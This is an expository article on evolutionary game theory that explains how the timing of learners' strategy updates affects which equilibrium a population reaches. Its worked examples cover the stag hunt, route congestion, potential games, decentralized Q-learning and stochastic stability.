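# How the timing of strategy updates decides which equilibrium a population of learners reaches

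## Games with several equilibria and the ways learners revise

A game is any situation in which each participant's gain depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Many games have several stable outcomes, or equilibria. A country's drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and an industry can settle on either of two technical standards. Once most people follow one option, nobody gains by switching alone. Equilibrium selection is the problem of working out which of these outcomes a group will reach. Evolutionary game theory and the theory of learning in games study this problem by modeling the group as a population of learners (animals, people, firms or computer programs) who play the game repeatedly and occasionally change what they do.

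The equilibrium such a population reaches depends on the payoffs, the starting point and the rule each learner uses to change strategy. It can also depend on whether the learners change together, one at a time or at different speeds. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) defended this sensitivity against the complaint that it makes the models arbitrary. They argued that if altering such details alters the equilibrium, then the setting in which people learn a game affects the outcome, and a theory of selection must account for it.

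### The stag hunt

A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every strategy profile (one strategy per player). A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its payoff by changing strategy alone. It is a strict equilibrium if any player who changed strategy alone would get a lower payoff.

The stag hunt is the standard small example with two strict equilibria. The story comes from Rousseau: hunters can bring down a deer only if each keeps to his post, and a passing hare tempts any of them to leave. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, puts numbers on a two-player version, with 4 for each hunter if both hunt stag, nothing for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does. Skyrms also allows a variant in which hare pays better when the other hunter is after stag, since nobody then competes for the hares. The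 payoffs here belong to that variant:

| Your strategy | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 2 |

A hunter who switches alone lowers their own payoff from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag, and from 2 to 0 if both were hunting hare, so both profiles are strict equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives both hunters a higher payoff.

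Let $p$ be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag. The expected payoff is $4p$ from stag and $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ from hare, so stag is the better choice only if $4p > 2 + p$, or $p > 2/3$. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the better reply to an opponent who plays each strategy half the time. Here it is the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

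The threshold has a general form. Write $a$ for the payoff of stag against stag, $b$ for stag against hare, $c$ for hare against stag and $d$ for hare against hare. Then stag needs a probability above

$$x^* = \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)},$$

which is the loss from leaving hare alone (2) divided by the sum of the losses from leaving either equilibrium alone (1 + 2). Hare is risk-dominant whenever this number exceeds one half. In Skyrms's simpler version, where hare always pays 3, it is 3/4.

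The same arithmetic applies to a large population whose members meet at random, with $p$ now the share who hunt stag. At $p = 2/3$ the two strategies have equal payoffs, which gives a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. This equilibrium isn't strict, and it matters mainly as a boundary. If agents move towards the strategy with the higher current payoff, shares above 2/3 lead to everyone hunting stag and shares below 2/3 lead to everyone hunting hare. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process reaches it, and here hare's basin is twice as wide as stag's.

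The better-known prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. In Skyrms's numbers, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect. Repeating the game can add a second equilibrium. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability 0.6, and that players choose between always defecting and a trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects. Two trigger players then expect 7.5 each in total and two defectors expect 5 each, while a defector who meets a trigger player expects 7 and the trigger player expects 4. This is a stag hunt, and the formula again gives a threshold of 2/3.

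Many results about timing concern potential games, in which one function $\Phi$ of the strategy profile records every player's gain from changing strategy alone. If a player's switch would raise its own payoff by 2, the switch raises $\Phi$ by 2 as well. The stag hunt is such a game: set $\Phi$ to 2 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ, and every single-player switch in the table matches. Both equilibria are peaks of $\Phi$, and hare is the higher peak although it pays less. (Signs vary. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games*, define the function the other way up, so that learners move downhill.)

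### Rules for changing strategy

A revision is a moment when an agent may change its strategy. A round is a moment when it plays, and an agent may play many rounds between revisions. Auletta and colleagues split any learning process into a selection rule, which determines who revises, and an update rule, which determines what those agents switch to. Five update rules recur in the literature.

Best response is the simplest revision rule. The agent switches to the strategy that gives the highest payoff against what the others are doing now. In the stag hunt, it chooses stag if more than two thirds of the others hunt stag and hare if fewer do. The agent is myopic because it treats everyone else's strategy as fixed, even when everyone else is revising at the same time.

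Logit response is a noisy best response. Suppose an agent has $n$ strategies, which would earn it $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ against what the others are doing now. It chooses strategy $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\beta \pi_k)}{\exp(\beta \pi_1) + \dots + \exp(\beta \pi_n)},$$

where $\beta$ measures precision. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss between all strategies, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches best response. Mistakes stay possible at any finite $\beta$, but costly ones become exponentially rarer than cheap ones. Take $\beta = 3$ in the two-player stag hunt. A hunter whose partner hunts hare chooses stag, at a cost of 2, about once in 400 revisions. If the partner hunts stag, the hunter chooses hare, at a cost of 1, about once in 21.

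An imitator looks at what others earn and decides whether to copy them. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) uses a common form of imitation, in which the revising player picks a role model at random and copies its strategy with probability $1/(1+\exp[-\beta(\pi_R - \pi_F)])$, where $\pi_R$ is the role model's payoff and $\pi_F$ the player's own. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half. In another version, described in Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, agents copy only someone who earns more, with probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In a large population, this produces the replicator dynamic, the best-known equation of evolutionary game theory. Imitators can't adopt a strategy that nobody uses, so modellers usually add a small chance of switching at random. Imitation can also favour the opposite strategy from best response. When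 a hare hunter is paired with a stag hunter, its best response is to switch to stag, which would earn it 4 instead of 3, but an imitator in its place sees a partner earning nothing and has little reason to copy.

Gradient ascent suits strategies that vary continuously, such as a price or a probability. The agent works out which direction of change would raise its payoff and takes a small step that way. If one hunter goes for stag with probability $x$ and the other with probability $y$, the slope of the first hunter's payoff with respect to $x$ is $3y - 2$, so the update is

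$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha(3y - 2),$$

with $x$ held between 0 and 1. The slope is positive exactly when $y$ exceeds 2/3. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. First-order methods use the slope itself; zeroth-order methods estimate it from payoffs alone, which is slower but asks less of the agent.

Q-learning needs no knowledge of the game. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each action $a$ is worth, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and then corrects the estimate for the action it took:

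$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha r,$$

where $r$ is the payoff it received. The full version keeps separate estimates for each state the agent may find itself in, and adds to $r$ a discounted estimate of what the next state is worth. *A payoff based learning procedure and its application to traffic games* studies a close relative, in which players choose by the logit rule from their current estimates and update only the one for the move they made. What an agent believes about a neglected action can therefore be very old.

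### Who revises, and when

None of these rules settles when an agent uses it. The general framework for that comes from Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, and Penna (2015), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, restates it compactly. Let $I$ be the set of players. A revision process is a probability measure $q$ on the subsets of $I$. At each moment chance draws a subset $J$ with probability $q(J)$; the players in $J$ all apply their update rule to the current profile, and everybody else stays put. Every player must belong to at least one subset with positive probability, since otherwise somebody never revises. Three cases matter most:

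- Simultaneous revision (synchronous): $q(I) = 1$. All agents revise at the same moment, every time.
- One-at-a-time revision: $q(J) > 0$ only if $J$ contains exactly one player. This is the usual sense of "asynchronous", though research on pricing algorithms also uses the word for an algorithm that updates its estimate only for the price it just charged.
- Independent revision: player $i$ revises with its own fixed probability $p_i$, strictly between 0 and 1, so that $q(J) = \prod_{i \in J} p_i \prod_{i \notin J} (1-p_i)$. Any subset may revise together, including nobody and everybody.

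For the mismatched pair of hunters, changing only the timing of revision can change the outcome, even when the payoffs, starting strategies and update rule stay the same. Suppose both use best response. Under simultaneous revision, the stag hunter switches to hare and the hare hunter switches to stag, and they keep swapping forever. Under one-at-a-time revision, the outcome depends on who revises first. If the stag hunter does, both end up hunting hare, and if the hare hunter does, both end up hunting stag. Under independent revision, they may swap a few times, but eventually one of them revises alone, and the pair stays at the equilibrium that results. If both hunters have the same probability of revising, each equilibrium is equally likely.

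Independent revision differs from one-at-a-time revision even when the revision probabilities are small. If a hundred agents each revise with probability 0.01 at every moment, one agent revises per moment on average, but exactly one revises only 37 percent of the time. Nobody revises another 37 percent of the time, and two or more revise the remaining 26 percent. Whether these joint revisions matter depends on the game, so anyone who ignores them when making a prediction is assuming that they don't matter in that game.

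Continuous-time models usually use Poisson clocks to make agents revise one at a time. Each agent has a clock that rings at random, and revises when it rings. The waiting times between rings are independent and exponentially distributed with some rate $R$, so the chance of a ring in the next second is the same however long the agent has waited. Sandholm shows that with $N$ such agents, rings arrive in the whole population at rate $NR$, and each agent is equally likely to be next. Two clocks ring at the same instant with probability zero, so agents never revise together. Blume (1994), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, uses the same device for players on a grid who respond only to their neighbours, and points out that one can ignore the clock times and study only the sequence of states from ring to ring, which has the same long-run behaviour. If the clocks run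 at different rates $r_i$, the next ring belongs to agent $i$ with probability $r_i / \sum_j r_j$.

The revision clocks are a modelling choice that needs justifying in each application. They suit people who reconsider a habit at odd moments, but work poorly where a calendar, a software release or shared news makes many agents revise at once.

Knowing which sets can revise together leaves four more things to write down.

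The update rate is how often each agent revises, and it need not be random. In *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games* (2025), gradient learners update at fixed intervals, which in one simulation are 7, 5 and 3 steps. If they start in phase, the two fastest revise together every 15 steps and all three every 105, so updates are neither always simultaneous nor always one at a time. The order can also depend on the state of play. *Interbank Lending Games* (2026) includes a process in which the lender most eager to improve its payoff goes first, an order that no fixed measure $q$ can describe.

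The learning rate is how far an agent moves at each revision, and people often confuse it with how often the agent revises. An agent that revises daily in tiny steps and one that revises yearly in a single jump may cover the same distance in a year, but anyone responding to them faces very different behavior during that year. In *Interbank Lending Games*, a parameter $\alpha$, greater than 0 and at most 1, sets the lenders' step size. When steps are small, the order of revision tends to matter less over short periods, because whoever moves second faces opponents who have barely changed. A single agent using best response in the stag hunt can't take small steps, because it must hunt either stag or hare.

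Agents may also revise their strategies using outdated information. Best response assumes that the agent sees the current profile, but an agent that takes time to observe and decide will sometimes respond to a profile that has since changed. Models with Poisson clocks leave out this delay because each revision takes effect at once. If deliberation takes longer than the gap between clock rings, two agents can respond to the same outdated profile, much as if they had revised together. Payoff records can also be outdated. In one version of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), each individual's payoff after a game is the average of its previous payoff and the latest result. The latest game has weight one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so some of the record comes from opponents who have since changed strategy.

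Last comes the number of games between revisions. In the same model, $m$ pairs play for every individual that revises, which works out at about $2m$ games per individual between its own revisions. Binmore and Samuelson go to the limit and let everyone play infinitely often in each period, so that an agent's average payoff reflects the whole population exactly. They regard frequent play and rare revision as the natural setting for evolutionary models. It is an assumption all the same, and it can move the boundary between basins. Suppose imitators copy anyone who earned more, by however little. If they compare long averages, stag spreads when its share exceeds 2/3. If they compare the result of a single game, a stag hunter has either 4, which beats any hare hunter, or 0, which loses to any, so stag spreads as soon as its share exceeds 1/2. (If the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff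 difference, luck averages out across the population and the boundary stays at 2/3.)

### Three questions about the same population

A forecast that "the population will coordinate on stag" could mean that play goes to stag from a given start, that it eventually stops there, or that it spends most of its time there in the long run.

In a large population with Poisson clocks, the direction of movement depends on which basin of attraction the population starts in. Sandholm gives a theorem that over any fixed stretch of time, as the population grows, the path of the shares stays arbitrarily close to the solution of a differential equation, the mean dynamic, with probability approaching one. The mean dynamic sets the rate of change of each strategy's share equal to inflow minus outflow. For best response in the stag hunt, with each clock ringing once per unit of time on average, the share $x$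 of stag hunters follows $\dot{x} = 1 - x$ above 2/3 and $\dot{x} = -x$ below it. A population that starts at 80 percent stag reaches 99 percent after three time units, while one that starts at 60 percent falls to 3 percent.

Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, compare two schedules for this kind of game. In one, everybody plays a best response in every period, and the whole population adopts the same strategy in a single step. In the other, which they call the Bernoulli dynamics, each player can reconsider with probability $\theta$ per period, and the population moves gradually. Both schedules usually move a large population in the same direction because the same threshold applies to everyone, whereas the schedule did affect the outcome for the pair of mismatched hunters.

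Play may never settle, because a starting point need not lie in the basin of any equilibrium. The swapping hunters never settle because of their update schedule, but in other cases the game itself prevents convergence. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolution and Learning in Games*, surveys constructions in which no reasonable deterministic process reaches equilibrium and the population cycles forever.

The long-run question has an interesting answer only if agents sometimes err or experiment, because then no equilibrium is permanent. A run of errors can move the population from one basin of attraction to another. Over an infinite horizon, the population visits every state repeatedly, and the share of time it spends in each, which does not depend on where it started, gives the stationary distribution. A state is stochastically stable if its share stays positive as the error rate goes to zero. In *Learning,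 Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed that ongoing errors can drastically narrow a set of several equilibria.

The term "long run" has more than one meaning in this literature. Binmore and Samuelson distinguish a short run, in which little has changed, from a medium run, in which the population starts to respond. In their long run, the population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it began. In their ultralong run, shocks have moved it between basins of attraction so often that its starting point no longer matters. Mailath, Kandori and Rob use "long-run equilibrium" for an outcome that belongs to the ultralong run in this scheme.

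Penna notes that under independent revision with logit response, the set of stochastically stable states depends only on which subsets of players can revise together. Every subset can, so the sizes of the revision probabilities don't affect the set. But they strongly affect which equilibrium the two mismatched hunters reach. If the stag hunter revises with probability 0.5 and the hare hunter with probability 0.1, the pair ends on hare five times in six.

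The answers can also contradict each other. With a very small chance of error, the population that starts at 80 percent stag goes to stag and stays there for a long while. Yet Skyrms reports that, with random encounters and rare errors, a population playing the stag hunt spends almost all its time, over the infinite horizon, in the state where everyone hunts hare. Both statements are correct, and which one is useful depends on how long the population has. Sandholm warns that when there are many agents or few errors, the agents can remain coordinated for a very long time on an equilibrium that is not stochastically stable.

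## Checking whether the population settles at all

A forecast of which equilibrium a population will reach takes for granted that it reaches one. The basic check leaves out errors and asks whether play stops changing when every agent that revises picks an exact best response. (Under logit response mistakes never cease, so a forecast can only give long-run shares.)

### Two hunters and a hundred drivers

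The mismatched hunters never settle when they revise simultaneously, because they keep swapping strategies. If they revise one at a time instead, they settle after a single switch.

When two players revise simultaneously, their choices form two separate chains, each of which works as if the players were taking turns. The first hunter's choice today responds to the second hunter's choice yesterday, which responded to the first hunter's choice the day before. The remaining choices form the other chain. The pair can settle only if both chains end at the same equilibrium. Here one chain stays at stag and the other at hare, so each hunter keeps switching between the two.

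Two players who revise simultaneously rarely settle in a random potential game with many strategies. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) draws the potential function at random and proves that the probability of ending in a two-step cycle approaches one as the number of strategies grows. Given enough strategies, at least 99 percent of games are cycling within about 16 steps. *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2024) shows that such a game has roughly half as many equilibria as each player has strategies, so the two interleaved chains of best responses that simultaneous revision creates can end at many different equilibria.

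If the players take turns instead, the same games always settle, within $2K$ steps when each player has $K$ strategies. Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* that the first mover's starting strategy is irrelevant, because the first move overwrites it. The other player's starting strategy decides the outcome, as it does for the hunters. When the roughly $K/2$ equilibria are ranked by potential, best first, turn-taking ends on average about $0.22K$ places down the list, only slightly better than the $0.25K$ expected from picking an equilibrium at random.

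Larger groups can cycle as well. Suppose 100 drivers choose between routes A and B, and each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on the chosen route. Sixty start on A and forty on B. A driver on A has a delay of 60 and would have a delay of 41 after switching alone, while a driver on B has a delay of 40 and would have a delay of 61. Under simultaneous best response, all sixty drivers on A switch to B. Everyone now has a delay of 100 and would have a delay of 1 after switching alone, so all 100 drivers switch to A. They then keep moving together between the two routes without end. The average delay is 52 at the start and 100 after every update.

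If drivers revise one at a time, the first to leave road A makes the split 59/41, and ten switches bring it to 50/50. Nobody moves after that, because a driver who switched would go from a road with 50 drivers to one with 51. If each reviser is chosen at random, reaching this split takes about 18 revisions on average, since drivers already on the emptier road stay there when chosen. Which drivers end up on each road depends on who revised early.

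If each driver instead revises independently with probability 0.1 at each moment, about six of the sixty drivers on A revise at the first moment, and all of them switch, leaving roughly 54/46. About five more switch at the next moment, which usually overshoots the even split by a driver or two, and then some come back. The traffic settles when the number of drivers revising on the busier road happens to equal its excess over 50. From 60/40 this takes about ten moments on average, or a hundred revisions. At a revision probability of 0.5, the traffic swings between roughly 67/33 and 33/67 and takes thousands of moments on average to reach 50/50 by chance. Both populations eventually settle with probability one, but someone who watched the second for a year of daily commutes would probably not see it settle.

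Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also simulated games with three and four players and 50 strategies per player, and simultaneous best response usually reached an equilibrium. They conjecture that this holds for larger groups, but it holds at best for potential games with random payoffs, where players have different reasons to move. The drivers, by contrast, all react to the same two numbers, so they all switch at the same time.

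### Why one-at-a-time revision stops in potential games

The drivers' game is a congestion game, and congestion games have a potential function. With $n_A$ drivers on A and $n_B$ on B, set

$$\Phi = -(1 + 2 + \dots + n_A) - (1 + 2 + \dots + n_B).$$

When a driver leaves A for B, the term $n_A$ leaves the first sum and $n_B + 1$ joins the second, so $\Phi$ rises by $n_A - (n_B + 1)$, which is what the driver saves.

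Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) give the short general proof in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*. Every switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, and therefore raises $\Phi$. Since $\Phi$ only goes up, play never returns to a profile it has left. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching alone. The order of revision doesn't matter for this argument, provided every player who could still gain eventually gets a turn.

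When drivers revise simultaneously, the potential $\Phi$ can fall even though each driver expects to gain by switching. With 60 drivers on A and 40 on the other road, each driver on A expects to save 19 by switching, and a single switch would raise $\Phi$ by 19. If all sixty switch, $\Phi$ falls by 2,400, from −2,650 to −5,050, because each driver calculated the saving for a road with 41 cars and the road ends up with 100.

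### Weakly acyclic games and inertia

The best-response graph of a game has a point for each strategy profile, and an arrow from one profile to another if a single player gets there by switching to a best response. Pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, are the points that no arrow leaves (ignoring ties). In a potential game the arrows never form a loop. Many games without a potential function are still weakly acyclic, meaning that from every profile at least one path of arrows leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other paths form loops. Marden and colleagues use a looser definition, in which the path can include any switch that improves the player's payoff, not only best responses.

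A population may never reach an equilibrium, even when a path to it exists, if the players update in the wrong order. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three players, two strategies each and one pure equilibrium. If the players revise in the order 1, 2, 3 repeatedly, then from one starting profile they cycle through the same four profiles forever. At some point in the cycle, a switch by another player would lead out of it, but the fixed order never gives that player the turn there, while a random order eventually does.

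Independent revision has the same effect, even though it lets several agents move at once. It works through inertia, a positive chance that an agent doesn't revise. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem by Young (2004) that under independent revision with best response, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic game.

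From any profile, some path of at most $L$ single switches leads to an equilibrium. At each moment there is a positive chance that the next player on the path revises and everybody else stays put. So from any profile, the population has probability at least some $q > 0$ of reaching an equilibrium within $L$ moments. The chance that it has not reached one after $mL$ moments is at most $(1-q)^m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

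This argument proves that play settles but gives no useful estimate of when. For the drivers with revision probability 0.1, the chance that exactly one driver switches at each of the next ten moments is about 3 in $10^{18}$. They still settle in about ten moments, because many other paths lead to a 50/50 split.

Rare experiments can replace inertia. In one procedure that Marden and colleagues analyse, each player knows only its own actions and payoffs. It normally repeats a baseline action, but with small probability $\varepsilon$ it tries a random one and adopts it if it gives a higher payoff than the baseline did. All players act at every step, but when $\varepsilon$ is small, experiments almost always happen one at a time. In any weakly acyclic game, the probability that the players are at an equilibrium at any sufficiently late step can be made as close to one as desired by choosing a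 small enough $\varepsilon$.

### Turn orders in randomly drawn games

Heinrich and colleagues studied games with every payoff drawn independently at random, in which players best-respond one at a time. About 63 percent of large random games have a pure equilibrium, and in the other 37 percent play never settles. When a game has a pure equilibrium and more than two players, players who update in random order almost always reach one, while players who update in a fixed rotation almost never do. For 40 players with two strategies each, the upper bound on the fixed rotation's chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is below 0.2 percent.

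The rotation fails because nothing in it is random. Let $q$ be the number of combinations of strategies that a player's opponents can play. When a player faces a combination it has faced before, it gives the same reply, and play repeats from there. As in the birthday problem, a repeat tends to come after about $\sqrt{q}$ steps, and each step has about one chance in $q$ of finding an equilibrium. The chance of reaching an equilibrium before play repeats is therefore roughly $1/\sqrt{q}$, up to factors that depend on the number of players. Longer repeating patterns with some random turns mixed in fall between a plain rotation and a fully random order. In simulations with three players, play settled more often under these patterns than under a plain rotation, but took more steps when it did.

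With two players, the order of updates does not affect whether play settles, because asking the same player a second time in a row changes nothing. When each player has $m$ strategies and $m$ is large, the chance of settling is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$, or 18 percent for a hundred strategies. The chance is higher when the players have some common interest. Mimun and colleagues gave both players the same payoff at each profile with probability $p$ and independent payoffs otherwise. For any fixed $p$ above zero, the chance that turn-taking reaches an equilibrium approaches one as the number of strategies grows.

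Johnston and colleagues explain why random update orders do so well. They call a game connected if best-response paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium, a stronger property than weak acyclicity. For a fixed number of strategies, the share of games that aren't connected, among those with a pure equilibrium and no ties, shrinks exponentially as players are added. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) put this share at about 1.3 percent for three players and 0.002 percent for four as the number of strategies grows without limit.

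In a connected game, players who revise in random order are sure to settle, but chance in who revises when can lead them from the starting profile to any of the game's equilibria. Potential games are a vanishing fraction of randomly drawn games with many players, yet standard models of traffic and of competing producers are potential games. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the odds in any particular market, though the results are a good reason to distrust a fixed rotation when the game's structure is unknown.

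### Q-learners whose learning phases overlap

A Q-learner's estimates become inaccurate if the other agents change their behavior while it is learning. One remedy is for all agents to keep their policies (one action for each state of the game) fixed for an agreed number of rounds, learn which actions do best against the others' fixed policies, and then revise together. Agents that different people built and run don't have the agreement this requires.

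Learners that update at different intervals can still converge. For gradient learners, *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games* bounds the squared distance to equilibrium after $T$ steps by a quantity that shrinks like $B^3 \ln(T/B)/T$, where a larger $B$ means more irregular updating. Doubling $B$ makes the bound nearly eight times larger at large $T$, but it still goes to zero as $T$ grows.

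Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, prove a comparable result for Q-learners in weakly acyclic games with several states. Each agent sees the current state, its own action and its own cost, and never the others' actions. It repeats these steps:

1. Start a learning phase of a length it chooses itself, with a fixed baseline policy.
2. In each round, play the baseline action, or with small probability $\rho$ a random one.
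3. After each round, update the estimate for the action it took, with a constant learning rate $\alpha$.
4. At the end of the phase, keep the baseline policy if the estimates rate it within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best in every state.
5. Otherwise keep it anyway with probability $\lambda$ (the inertia), or with probability $1-\lambda$ switch to a random policy among those within $\delta$ of the best.

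The constant learning rate steadily reduces the influence of old data. At $\alpha = 0.08$, an old estimate keeps only 1.5 percent of its weight after 50 further updates of the same entry. Earlier algorithms of this family used decreasing rates, so data from before an opponent switches strategy can distort their estimates for a very long time.

Phase lengths may differ, but all must lie between $T$ and $RT$ rounds for some fixed ratio $R$. Otherwise one agent could revise so often that another never completed an undisturbed stretch of learning. With $N$ agents, this condition means that time divides into active periods, in which every agent gets between 1 and $R+1$ chances to revise, and quiet gaps of at least $T/N$ rounds, in which nobody revises. If $T$ is large enough, every agent has time in each gap to learn accurate values for the current policies.

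If the agents are at an equilibrium when a gap begins, their estimates very probably confirm by its end that their policies are best responses, so nobody switches in the next active period. If they are not at an equilibrium, weak acyclicity guarantees a path to one along which a single agent switches to a best response at each step. With positive probability, the next agent on that path switches once during the active period, while inertia keeps the others in place even if they also have chances to revise. Everyone then learns about the new situation during the next gap, and the next step can follow in the next active period.

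The chance of reaching equilibrium this way has a lower bound that doesn't depend on $T$. Smaller learning rates and longer phases push the chance of leaving equilibrium as low as one likes, so the population spends nearly all its time there. Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated two agents with two states and two actions, phases of 5,000 to 15,000 rounds and $\lambda = 0.2$. Of 500 trials, 26.4 percent happened to start at an equilibrium, 62 percent were at one after 10,000 rounds and 98.4 percent after 40,000, by which time an agent had finished about four phases. (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, extend the synchronised original to agents that shift gradually towards a newly learned policy.)

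### Games that no schedule settles

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whichever sides the coins show, the loser wants to switch, so best-response updating never settles under any schedule.

A pure equilibrium may also exist and be out of reach. Marden and colleagues give an example that amounts to matching pennies with a third strategy for each player (U for the row player, R for the column player). The row player's payoff comes first:

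| | C | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| U | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (U, R), which gives both players a payoff of 1. From (M, L), the column player's best response is to switch to C, after which the row player switches to D, the column player to L, and the row player back to M. The best response to M or D is always L or C, and the best response to L or C is always M or D, so once play is among these four profiles, it stays there whether the players revise together, in turn or at random. Play can reach the equilibrium if the row player accepts any improvement instead of only the best one. At (M, C), it may then choose U for a gain of 0.1, after which the column player chooses R.

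However, no simple change of rule works in every game. Johnston and colleagues recount a theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) about rules that use only a player's own preferences and the last strategy profile. With four or more players, or three players with at least three strategies each, no such rule reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The proof uses a loop of profiles, at each of which exactly one player wants to switch. The others can't see that player's payoffs, so they can't rule out that the profile is an equilibrium. A rule that stays at equilibria must therefore keep their strategies fixed. Only the player who wants to switch moves, which leads to the next profile on the loop, where the same reasoning applies.

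## Finding the equilibrium that rare errors select

Foster and Young (1990) began the search for stochastically stable states, those where a population's share of time does not shrink to zero as errors become rare. Mailath and colleagues (1993) and Young (1993) showed how to find these states by counting the errors needed to move from one state to another.

### Counting errors

The procedure has four steps.

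1. Leave errors out and list the states where play stops. (If play can end in a cycle, the whole cycle counts as one state.)
2. For every ordered pair of states on the list, find the smallest number of errors that takes the population from the first to the second. Best responses along the way are free.
3. For each state, find the cheapest tree into it. A tree gives every other state one outgoing arrow, so that following the arrows from anywhere leads to the chosen state. Its cost is the total number of errors along its arrows.
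4. Pick the state whose cheapest tree costs least. That state is stochastically stable, and if several tie, all of them are.

The trees come from an exact formula for Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. The long-run share of time the chain spends in a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees into that state, where each tree contributes the product of its arrows' probabilities. If an error has probability $\varepsilon$, an arrow that takes $r$ errors has probability roughly $\varepsilon^r$, so a tree that takes $c$ errors in total contributes roughly $\varepsilon^c$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the tree with the fewest errors outweighs the rest.

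With two equilibria, each tree is a single arrow. In a stag hunt with eleven hunters, one hunter at a time revises their strategy in response to the other ten. Stag is the best response if more than two thirds of those ten, so at least seven, hunt stag.

If everyone starts out hunting stag, three errors leave eight stag hunters, each of whom sees seven others and stays. After a fourth error, each remaining stag hunter sees only six others, so hare becomes its best response, and error-free revisions can take the population the rest of the way. Leaving all-stag therefore takes 4 errors. Leaving all-hare takes 7, because a hare hunter has to see seven stag hunters before stag becomes its best response. Both routes pass through the state with seven stag hunters and four hare hunters, where everybody wants to switch and the next hunter to revise determines which equilibrium the population moves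 toward. The tree into all-hare needs 4 errors and the tree into all-stag needs 7, so all-hare is stochastically stable, although it gives each hunter a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

A 1 percent error rate already gives lopsided weights. Let $\mu(k)$ be the long-run share of time with $k$ stag hunters. Only one hunter switches at a time, so in the long run the population goes from $k-1$ to $k$ as often as it comes back, and

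$$\frac{\mu(k)}{\mu(k-1)} = \frac{12-k}{k}\cdot\frac{\text{chance that the reviser picks stag}}{\text{chance that the reviser picks hare}}.$$

In both directions the reviser sees $k-1$ stag hunters among the others, so the second fraction is 1/99 for $k$ up to 7 and 99 for $k$ from 8 to 11. When all eleven ratios are multiplied, the head counts cancel, leaving $99^4/99^7 = 1/99^3$. All-hare is therefore 970,299 times as likely as all-stag. All eleven hunt hare about 90 percent of the time, and for most of the remaining time exactly one hunts stag.

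At a 10 percent error rate, the odds fall to 729 to 1. With 101 hunters and a 1 percent error rate, the counts are 34 and 67, and the odds are about $10^{66}$ to 1. These odds compare shares of time over an infinite future and don't measure how soon a population leaves all-stag.

For $N$ agents with threshold $x^*$, leaving all-hare takes about $x^*N$ errors and leaving all-stag takes about $(1-x^*)N$. In a large population, rare errors therefore select the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Mailath and colleagues showed for symmetric two-strategy games. Young reached the same conclusion from a different model, in which one player from each of several populations plays each round and best-responds to a sample of recent rounds.

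The trees matter once there are three or more equilibria. Suppose an industry can settle on standard A, B or C, and that these are the numbers of errors needed to move between them:

| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | – | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | – |

The tree into A that requires the fewest errors runs from B to C to A and requires six. The minimum is five for B and four for C, whose tree runs from A to B to C. Rare errors therefore select C, even though leaving C takes only two errors and leaving A takes three. A is not selected because a population that has left it needs five errors to return, while moving between B and C takes few.

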